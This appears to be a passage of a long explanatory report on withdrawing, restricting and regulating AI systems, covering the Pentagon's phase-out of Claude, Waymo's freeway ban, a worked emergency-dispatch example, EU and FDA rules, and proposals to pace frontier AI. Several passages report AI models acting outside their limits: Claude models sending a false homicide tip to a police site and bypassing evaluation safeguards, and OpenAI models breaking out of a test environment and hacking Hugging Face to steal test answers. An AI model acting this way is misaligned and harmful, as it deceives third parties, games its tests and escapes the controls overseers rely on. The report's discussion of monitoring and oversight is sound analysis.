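In 2026 the US Defense Department withdrew an AI model that many of its staff relied on, because of a contract dispute rather than a malfunction. Anthropic refused to let the department use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline for phasing Claude out. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American forces used Claude in the war.

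CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the written order gave commanders 180 days to remove the technology. Only the department's chief information officer could grant exceptions, and only for critical missions with no viable alternative. Units requesting an exception had to submit a plan for managing the risk. This is a sensible way to handle dependence during a withdrawal, because each unit has to identify what it can't do without.

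In Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), the head of one contractor said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Others delayed the change because they were still building automated workflows with Claude, and one federal agency planned to move slowly, hoping the dispute would end first.

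Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that Maven, the military's main platform for organising intelligence, had moved months earlier. That is hard to reconcile with *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, in which sources said the department was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran, and described it as embedded in Maven. On 5 October the department said it had stopped using Claude, 220 days after Hegseth's announcement and more than five weeks after the deadline.

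Those seven months are an imperfect measure of replacement time, because some staff were stalling and others were fighting a war. The department also had advantages most organisations lack, such as contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI. But withdrawals usually involve reluctant staff and bad timing, so a register that allowed a few weeks to switch suppliers would have been badly wrong. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute.

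A withdrawal may also turn out to be temporary, which complicates planning. Contractors had to choose between rebuilding fully around another model and leaving Anthropic's in a way that would let them return quickly. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Defense Department's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government was still opposing that request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

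### Restricting a system instead of stopping it

The dispatch service has better options than leaving the faulty system as it is or switching it off. Suppose the service gets 50 calls a day in which the caller can't speak freely, and all 10 daily errors occur in those calls.

| Response | People in danger who go without prompt help, per day |
|---|---|
| Leave the system on | 10 |
| Switch it off, with 12 dispatchers | 35 |
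| Dispatchers take 300 calls at random, the system takes the rest | 7 |
| Dispatchers approve every decision and catch half the errors | 5 |
| Dispatchers take every call of the affected kind | Less than 0.1 |
| Switch it off, with 40 dispatchers | 0.1 |

Narrowing the system's use works best here, but only because the service knows where the fault is and can recognise the affected calls as they come in. Otherwise, it could send the system fewer calls or restore human approval. Approval would occupy all 12 dispatchers, and how much it helped would depend on how many errors they caught.

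On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless taxis drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, one tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets the same day, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

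The restriction left most of the service running. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts 15 metropolitan areas with driverless rides, of which only the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin had them on freeways. Rides on city streets continued everywhere, as did freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that losing freeways could change the routes, length and price of trips. This is a modest inconvenience for riders who can call an ordinary taxi, which helps explain why the DMV could act even though Waymo says nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents. Waymo's good overall crash record did not prevent the restriction, because the DMV was acting on a particular weakness.

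Restricting only part of a service sometimes doesn't address the problem. In May 2026 Waymo stopped all rides in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into floodwater. A day later it stopped only freeway rides in four other areas because of problems in construction zones, as SFist (2026) reports. Water can collect on any street, so banning rides on one type of road would have done little to keep cars out of floodwater in Houston.

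Restrictions can also cover just a small area. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes rules that let emergency officials electronically order a company's fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. This should help at a fire if the cars can still move, but it would have been less useful for the taxis that were waiting for remote help during San Francisco's blackout.

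### Settling the terms before deployment

Before deployment, the operator should decide which events trigger a pause, who may order it, what takes over, and what evidence is needed to restart the system. These decisions are harder once the system is in use, because the people making them may have to admit that they bought the wrong product, and preparing a fallback takes time.

The dispatch service's plan might begin like this:

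| Trigger | Who orders the pause | What takes over | What to show before restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors concentrated in one kind of call | Shift supervisor | Dispatchers answer those calls | 300 acted calls of that kind without a grave error |
| Errors across all calls | Shift supervisor | Dispatchers approve decisions or take a share of calls | 3,000 calls without a grave error while dispatchers stay in charge |
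| No response from the system for one minute | Automatic switch | Dispatchers, then the neighbouring service | Cause found, and a successful test under a full load of calls |

The supervisor shouldn't need permission to pause the system, because finding a manager at night takes time and every caller until then gets the faulty system. Restarting is less urgent as long as the fallback is handling the calls, so someone without a stake in the supplier's contract can check the evidence first. The plan should also list outside events, such as a blackout or a flood warning, that can justify restricting the system before it makes an error.

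### False alarms and missed faults

The second trigger needs a numerical threshold. Grave errors are too rare to count daily, but reviewers can count all wrong urgency rankings, most of which do no harm. Suppose they check 200 of each day's 1,000 calls, which takes about two full shifts at five minutes a call. If the system normally ranks 1% of calls wrongly and a bad update raises this to 3%, the average number of errors in the sample rises from two to six.

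The two overlap because, by chance, a healthy system sometimes makes many wrong rankings in a day and a faulty one sometimes makes few. If each call is ranked wrongly with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of exactly i wrong rankings in the sample is C(200, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(200−i), where C(200, i) is the number of ways to choose i calls out of 200. The chance of an alarm on any one day is the sum of these chances for every i at or above the threshold.

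| Alarm at | False alarms a year | Chance of catching the fault on its first day | Chance of missing it for a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 wrong rankings | 52 | 85% | Almost none |
| 6 wrong rankings | 6 | 56% | 0.3% |
| 8 wrong rankings | 0.4 | 25% | 13% |

The best threshold depends on the fallback. With 40 dispatchers, pausing unnecessarily for a day does very little harm, so the service can set the alarm at four. With 12, stopping completely for a day after each of 52 false alarms would mean that about 1,800 people in danger get no answer every year.

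A service with a weak fallback should therefore set a low threshold for a response that disrupts little. For example, reviewers who find four wrong rankings could check another 200 calls that day, and the supervisor would restrict the system only if they found four more. This cuts false alarms to about seven a year and still catches the fault on its first day 73% of the time. A single threshold of six gives nearly as many false alarms and catches the fault on its first day only 56% of the time. While the system is healthy, reviewers would need to do the extra checking on about one day in seven.

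Frequent false alarms also tempt people to dismiss real ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automatic monitors that flagged flawed practice tasks used to train the company's models. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of these warnings as false positives, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. The dispatch service could ask a second reviewer to confirm each dismissal.

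A threshold helps only if someone looks at the results in time. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by government agencies. In one case, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October.

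Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and nine more to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". Faster reporting would have saved at most nine of those 81 days. Anthropic stopped the automated test responsible once it found the case, but a pause only prevents further harm. If a fault in the dispatch system caused 10 grave errors a day and also went unnoticed for 72 days, it would harm 720 people before anyone could respond.

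The false homicide tip did little damage because the Philadelphia police site marked it as spam. Staff also review every tip before acting on it, according to FOX 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website*. Both safeguards belonged to the police, who hadn't agreed to take part in the test.

### Evidence for a restart

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, as The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports. It could suspend access this broadly because the restriction applied to its own tests and took nothing away from customers. In the company's trials, its new tools for detecting and blocking unsafe behaviour stopped all the reported cases. That check is necessary,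 but it is weak evidence for restoring access because developers can fit a tool to cases they already know. A better test would use cases the developers have never seen.

Waymo voluntarily paused its freeway service in May, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June over closed ramps and construction zones, and resumed freeway rides in July. In November its cars were driving into closures again. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV cited this history, saying the new incidents came despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions.

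Ordinary freeway driving would have provided little evidence of whether the repair worked, because a car tests the repair only when it meets a closure. Suppose cars with the old software drove into 1 of every 500 closures they met. By the 3/N rule, the company would need about 1,500 closures without an incursion to show, with 95% confidence, that the new software did better. It could run these tests more safely with a specialist behind the wheel, and faster on a test track, though staged closures may be less varied than real ones.

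This time the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Those conditions fit the failures well, but the department has not publicly specified a failure rate or number of encounters, so outsiders can't tell how close Waymo is to meeting them. By 18 November neither side had announced a date for freeway rides to return.

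A weak fallback makes it harder to wait for good evidence. The dispatch service can let its repaired system process calls silently while people answer them, and compare the results. It would collect 3,000 calls in three days with 40 dispatchers, but would need ten days with 12. If it kept the system off for those ten days, about 350 people in danger would go unanswered, so its managers would face heavy pressure to restart sooner. Replaying recorded calls would speed up part of the check, but it wouldn't test how frightened callers react to the system's questions.

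Even 3,000 calls without a grave error are only enough to support the claim that the system makes at most 1 such error in 1,000 calls, while the service requires fewer than 1 in 100,000. The system should therefore restart with a small share of calls and expand in stages, as it did the first time, while dispatchers handle as many of the remaining calls as they can.

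## Laws and regulators that can hold deployment back

A service that has to turn people away while its system is off is poorly placed to judge whether the repaired system is ready. Driverless cars in California need a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, so the department can keep Waymo off the freeways until it sees better evidence. Most AI systems don't need a permit, and some of the laws that cover them apply only after people get hurt.

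### Who has to prove what

In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany, in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewer, had no proof that the drug was dangerous, but she kept asking the company for better evidence that it was safe. By late 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects. More than 10,000 babies were affected worldwide, but only 17 known cases were in the United States. If Kelsey had needed proof of harm to refuse the application, Americans could have bought the drug for about a year before doctors found the link.

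Liability puts the burden on the injured person instead. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver was using the company's driver-assistance software. The verdict took six years, although the prospect of such damages can make a company careful much earlier. Liability is a weaker deterrent for a company that couldn't pay. A supplier worth £50 million can lose no more than that, whether its hospital system does £100 million of harm or £500 million.

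EU liability rules for products sold after 9 December 2026 treat software as a product. An injured person must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can presume a defect if the maker withholds evidence.

| Legal tool | Who has to prove what | What happens until then | How quickly it can react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Maker: the system is safe enough | Nobody uses it | Months or years to approve, days to withdraw |
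| Conditional permit | Maker: it meets the conditions for each step | It runs within limits | Days |
| Supervised, time-limited trial | Maker: a small test is safe enough | A few people use it | Days, and the trial ends by itself |
| Mandatory human involvement | Maker and user: people can oversee it | It runs with a person in charge | Seconds, if the person notices |
| Ban | Regulator: someone has broken the ban | Nobody may use it | Often years to pass or lift |
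| Liability | Injured person: it caused the harm | It runs freely | Years |

The third column matters most when regulators are late, because a drug stays off the market during a slow review, whereas AI stays in use while regulators work on the rules for it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act combines several of these tools. Since February 2025 it has banned practices such as social scoring and most emotion recognition at work and in schools. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On 2 December 2026 the EU also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

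The Act's heaviest duties are for high-risk systems, and its list of high-risk uses includes ranking emergency calls and dispatching ambulances. The dispatch service's supplier would have to manage risks, test accuracy, keep records and design the system for human oversight. For most uses on the list, the supplier has to show that its system complies, but it can do this through its own assessment and declaration, without outside approval before the system goes on sale.

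These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, they now start on 2 August 2028. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, thought the original date was practically impossible to meet. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* mentions reports of lobbying by technology companies and concerns raised by Washington. Lobbying may have contributed to the delay, but the standards were in fact missing.

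The European Commission had proposed that the new duties for high-risk AI systems start six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards and other tools were ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Parliament and the member states rejected this in favour of fixed dates. The Commission's proposal would have delayed the rules rather than deployment, although it resembles a safeguard for pacing deployment. The later the standards arrived, the longer companies could have deployed high-risk systems without the new duties.

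Systems already on sale when the duties begin are exempt as long as their design doesn't change significantly. Selling one unit is enough to exempt the whole model. If a supplier sells one copy of its dispatch system on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version to other services, while a rival that launches a week later must comply in full. This gives suppliers a reason to launch early and to avoid major improvements, including ones that would make the system safer. The exemption may not last long for AI that changes every few months, depending on which changes count as significant.

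### Rules that require a person in charge

The AI Act's rule on human oversight is unusually specific. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires a high-risk system to let its overseers understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it safely with a button or something similar. The supplier must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

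Awareness is a modest goal, and training didn't stop planted errors from misleading the doctors in the Pakistani trial. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests don't suit a requirement like this one. It adds that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but vaguer rules. An inspector could confirm in an hour that every dispatcher has a training certificate, but finding out how many of the system's errors the dispatchers catch would take weeks of testing with planted mistakes. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum for how many they must catch.

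The article also does not require a staffed fallback, so the dispatch service could have a working stop button and still leave 700 calls a day unanswered after pressing it.

The 2026 changes also loosened a broader training duty. Firms that supply or use AI previously had to ensure their staff knew enough about it, but now only have to take measures to support that knowledge. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that people who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent.

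### Medical software that keeps changing

Approval suits products that stay the same, but AI software often changes. In the United States, medical software that counts as a device generally needs the FDA's permission before sale, and a significant change can require a new application. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe in advance which changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and how they could affect patients. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can release those changes without applying again. Other changes may still need a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

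The maker of a program that finds fractures on X-rays might plan to retrain it for new scanners and promise not to release any version that misses more fractures than the last. Every update partly resets a system's safety record, and such a plan helps because everyone knows beforehand what evidence a new version needs. But the FDA approves only the test, not each version's result. The plan is also hard to apply when the program runs on a rented language model that its owner changes without warning.

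In August 2026 the FDA asked for views on medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes a framework that would rate a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Independence ranges from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. An AI that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank below one that orders clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke, even if both were similarly supervised.

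Devices would be tested much as doctors are, first with exams and then in something like supervised practice, where a device might process real cases while clinicians make the decisions without it. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, such as repeated tests and clinicians' reviews of sample cases. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper and doesn't propose any policy. Comments on it closed on 19 October.

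Experience with drugs is a reason to be careful about allowing early deployment in exchange for later evidence. Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs on early signs of benefit, on condition that the maker confirms the benefit later. In 2024 Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 such approvals of cancer drugs that were more than five years old. Later trials had demonstrated a clinical benefit in only 20 of them. Patients with advanced cancer may reasonably accept that uncertainty, but people using a symptom checker have less reason to. A permit that expires unless the maker supplies the promised evidence would keep the burden of proof on the maker.

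Hospitals also build AI for their own use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for academic medical centres. The rules he proposes would regulate the centres' models, but not as commercial devices.

### Driverless vehicles in three countries

American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve vehicles before sale, though it can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. The main federal obstacle to driverless cars has been equipment rules written for human drivers, and NHTSA is removing some of them. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* covers a proposal to stop requiring brake pedals in highly automated cars. Land Line's *DOT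 clearing path for driverless vehicles* describes another proposal, which would drop the requirement for manual turn-signal controls in vehicles that only a computer can drive. The public comment period for the turn-signal proposal closed on 26 November 2026.

These proposals remove barriers without adding a test of how well the car drives. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the federal government was also developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

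For now, states set most of the rules for autonomous vehicles on their roads, and those rules differ widely. California issues permits in stages. Washington, D.C. allows testing only with a human safety driver. *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* (Fox 5 DC) describes a bill that would allow driverless testing and then limited passenger services, with a cap of 800 vehicles across all companies. A fixed cap limits the harm from an undiscovered fault, but the council would have to revise it as evidence arrived to keep the pace of deployment in line with that evidence. Waymo has driven over 300,000 miles in the city with people in the cars. At the rate the IIHS researchers used, human drivers would average about one crash over that distance, so the local record can't yet support strong conclusions. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*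 (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that driverless trucks have met public wariness and lawsuits as they move from testing to deployment.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle can't legally drive itself until the government authorises it, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. It must drive at least as well as a careful and competent human driver, which is a stricter standard than matching the average driver. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027 and to allow small passenger pilots from spring 2026. Permits for such services can last up to five years. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer first pays people injured by a self-driving car and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so victims don't have to pursue a claim against the manufacturer.

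China approves car models nationally, and cities issue permits for where they can run. In December 2025, the industry ministry conditionally approved two models that can drive themselves on certain roads in Beijing and Chongqing, with a person ready to take over. Permits also let regulators respond quickly, as in the reported freeze after Baidu's outage in Wuhan. Including Baidu's competitors makes sense if their cars might have the same fault, but it is unfair to them if they don't.

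### Airliners with one pilot awake

Large airliners in Europe need two pilots, and long flights often carry extra ones so the crew can rest. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, which could reduce the number of pilots these flights carry. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, requires such flights to be at least as safe as today's.

The agency commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether these operations would be as safe as current ones. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They drew on interviews, a large survey and two sets of simulator experiments, in which a solo period lasted 150 minutes.

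One difficulty is noticing that the pilot has fallen ill. A simulation study suggested that a colleague in the next seat takes about 90 seconds on average to notice. Sensors that track a pilot's eyes or heart rate are less accurate, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired.

The sleeping pilot also can't help immediately, because people can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. The trial procedure told pilots to wait 15 minutes before taking part in decisions, but most found this hard to follow when something had gone wrong. In one scenario, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and nobody corrected the mistake until the other pilot returned to the cockpit. Toilet breaks are another problem for a pilot flying alone, since healthy pilots need one about every two hours.

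The evidence does not prove that solo cruising is dangerous. One experiment found no effect of grogginess on the crew's performance, though few pilots took part. Rutten and colleagues often couldn't judge the proposed solutions because manufacturers hadn't supplied details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot. When the applicant has to demonstrate equal safety, missing information is a reason to wait. If liability had been the only constraint, airlines could have started solo cruising without supplying those details.

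The report doesn't bind EASA, but AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) says the agency wants more research and new cockpit technology before it moves forward. Airport Technology's *EASA suspends single pilot operations* notes that pilots' unions opposed the idea. The unions have jobs to protect as well as relevant experience. Waiting does little harm here, because flights continue with two pilots and the researchers expected no economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed limits on working hours. Delaying a system that would save lives does much more harm.

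### School districts that said no

An institution can also limit its own deployment of AI without waiting for a law. In September 2026, the two largest American school districts announced limits on students' use of generative AI. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

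The narrower New York ban protects pupils who are still learning to read, write and calculate, and who may have the most to lose if a machine does the work for them. The experiment with junior programmers supports this worry, though it tested adults in a single session. The Los Angeles moratorium also covers teenagers who will soon use these tools at work. Neither district can do much about pupils using the tools for homework.

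A moratorium helps people learn only if someone collects evidence in the meantime. Los Angeles can't compare classes with and without AI while the limit applies to everyone. It could allow a few supervised classes to use AI and then test all the students without it, or rely on results from other districts.

### Objections to holding back

Critics of regulation often complain that rules are out of date before they take effect. The requirement for a brake pedal in a driverless car is a fair example. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes mostly postponed this problem without fixing it. Rules about results last longer than rules about equipment. Britain's "careful and competent" standard will still make sense whatever sensors cars have in ten years. But deciding what evidence would satisfy it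 takes more skill than checking for a pedal.

Approval can also favour large firms, which can afford to wait. Ariel Stern's 2017 study of high-risk medical devices found that the first company to bring a new type of device to the FDA waited about 34% longer than those that followed, and that small firms were less likely to go first. The EU has responded with lighter paperwork and lower fines for firms with fewer than 750 employees, subject to financial limits. Reducing paperwork for these firms is reasonable, but it would be a mistake to relax requirements for safety evidence, because a wrongly ranked emergency call does the same harm whatever the size of the firm that wrote the software. The AI Act's exemption for systems already on sale, however, helps established suppliers against newcomers of any size.

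Companies sometimes leave places with strict rules for places with lax ones. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars because the company had refused to get a permit, and Uber moved them to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian there, and the state suspended the company's tests. But Waymo runs a large service in California despite having to get permits, presumably because the market is worth the trouble.

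The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and hand leadership in medical AI to other countries. Medical devices, many of which Europe used to approve sooner than the United States, provide some evidence on what patients gain and lose from earlier approval. Thomas Hwang and colleagues reported in 2016 that 27% of new devices approved first in Europe later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States. The two groups of devices may have differed in other ways, and European patients also got the useful ones earlier. Still, a place that attracts products by requiring less evidence can expect more of their faults to be discovered through use on its own patients.

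A strict regulator can work quickly if it has enough staff. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. The median approval time for a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to Congress's auditors. They also found that companies later withdrew a larger share of drugs for safety reasons, though the size of the difference depended on the years compared.

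A regulator with too few experts may let companies check themselves. The US aviation regulator delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software acting on a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. Aviation has one of the most demanding approval systems in the world, and it still failed when the applicant's employees did the checking. Regulators grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash, which they could do because it needed their permission to fly.

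AI regulators are starting with fewer resources. The EU's 2026 regulation tells the Commission to give its AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, which suggests that lawmakers were worried about a shortage. When a national authority asks the office to act against a system under its exclusive supervision, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. If a faulty dispatch system made 10 grave errors a day, each harming one person, it would harm about 1,200 people in four months, so the dispatch service still needs a supervisor who can restrict the system the same night.

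## Proposals to slow the development of the most capable AI

A permit for driverless taxis or an approval for medical software covers one kind of use, but companies can build a general-purpose AI model into thousands of services at once. On the day a developer releases a new model, its customers can add it to helplines, hospital software and emergency dispatch, before any regulator of those services has examined it. Some people therefore want to control how fast companies develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, as well as how fast others adopt it.

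Slowing development means training stronger models later, or making less use of existing models to build their successors. Slowing deployment means releasing finished models later or to fewer people. A company can do either without the other, since it could stop training new models and still sell its current one to everybody, or keep training without releasing anything.

Rules about releasing models can miss harm caused by models still inside the company developing them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

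Developers also use their models to build the next ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If each model speeds up the development of its successor, people have less time to study it before the next one arrives.

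### From a request for tools to limits on training

Quartz (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests and to let the government block or delay dangerous deployments. Later proposals dealt more directly with development.

On 28 July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing progress, in case the world needs them. The letter wouldn't limit anything by itself. They argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi quotes a count showing that about 10% of Anthropic's staff and 3% of OpenAI's had signed. The signatories included Anthropic's chief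 executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the letter. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, complained that the letter played down the danger.

The next week, a forecasting group published four ways for the US government to do what the letter described. The proposals, in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, treat development and deployment very differently:

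| Option | Limit on development | Effect on deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | No improvement of frontier models, including unreleased ones | All computing power can serve customers |
| Minimum shares of computing power | About 5% left for making models more capable, after 25% for published safety research | At least 70% serves customers |
| Lag on research models | Only models trained at least nine months ago can help with AI research | The public can use a new model before its maker can use it for research |
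| Cap on risk | Each company stays below a set risk of existential catastrophe, such as 1% a month | Depends on what the company does to stay below the cap |

The group wants companies to publish their safety research because auditors would struggle to tell it apart from work that makes models more capable. A company that had to share its results with competitors would have little reason to disguise capabilities work as safety research. But it might avoid testing its most valuable code, which would make the safety research less useful.

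The first two options could speed up deployment. If a company developing AI at full speed uses 45% of its computing power for customers, as in one economic model of these proposals, the 70% minimum would raise that share by more than half, and a complete pause would more than double it. Companies would probably cut prices or look for new uses to fill the extra capacity, so services could come to depend on AI faster while the models improved more slowly.

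A cap on risk of 1% a month is loose. It allows a risk of about 1 in 73,000 per hour, some 14,000 times the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and the catastrophe would be far worse. Three companies that each ran a 1% monthly risk would reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its example figure of 1% is enormously high. It chose the figure because it guesses that development at full speed would carry a 75% risk of AI taking over irreversibly, and that the United States could reduce this to about 40% by acting alone, without losing its lead over China.

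Its members disagree about whether to slow down sharply now. They all support trying milder limits first and slowing down sharply once AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030.

### What Amodei proposed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that the Hugging Face attack and the recent acceleration of AI research convinced him. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn much from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

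Under his plan, developers would give outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a deal with authoritarian states. Only the agreed limits would slow development, and he didn't say how strict they should be. He ruled out halting training.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) was more specific, outlining five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains them in detail. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally and when they release it. Government agencies or approved outsiders would test the models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk to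 society was unacceptable. Outside evaluators would work inside each company. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and a regulator could extend the wait. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, the authorities could stop its training or deployment unless its safeguards met the standard for that level.

The waiting period limits only development, because the company could sell the model in the meantime. Anthropic has begun testing a shorter, 14-day version, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security research. If a company finishes a frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait keeps each one out of capability research for about 8% of the time until the next arrives, and a 90-day wait for about half. Under the AI Futures Project's nine-month lag, the company would never use its newest model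 for that research. A fixed wait slows research more as progress speeds up. If a new model arrived every three months, a 90-day wait would keep the newest one out of capability research almost all the time.

Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January, delaying development by at least six weeks. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues, and that it had separately paused general releases of new frontier models, which delayed deployment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

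### Who should set the pace

In September, Amodei's rivals supported his call to slow AI development. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to admit outside evaluators too, while Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right." Agreeing required little of them, because none of them had to slow down unless the others did.

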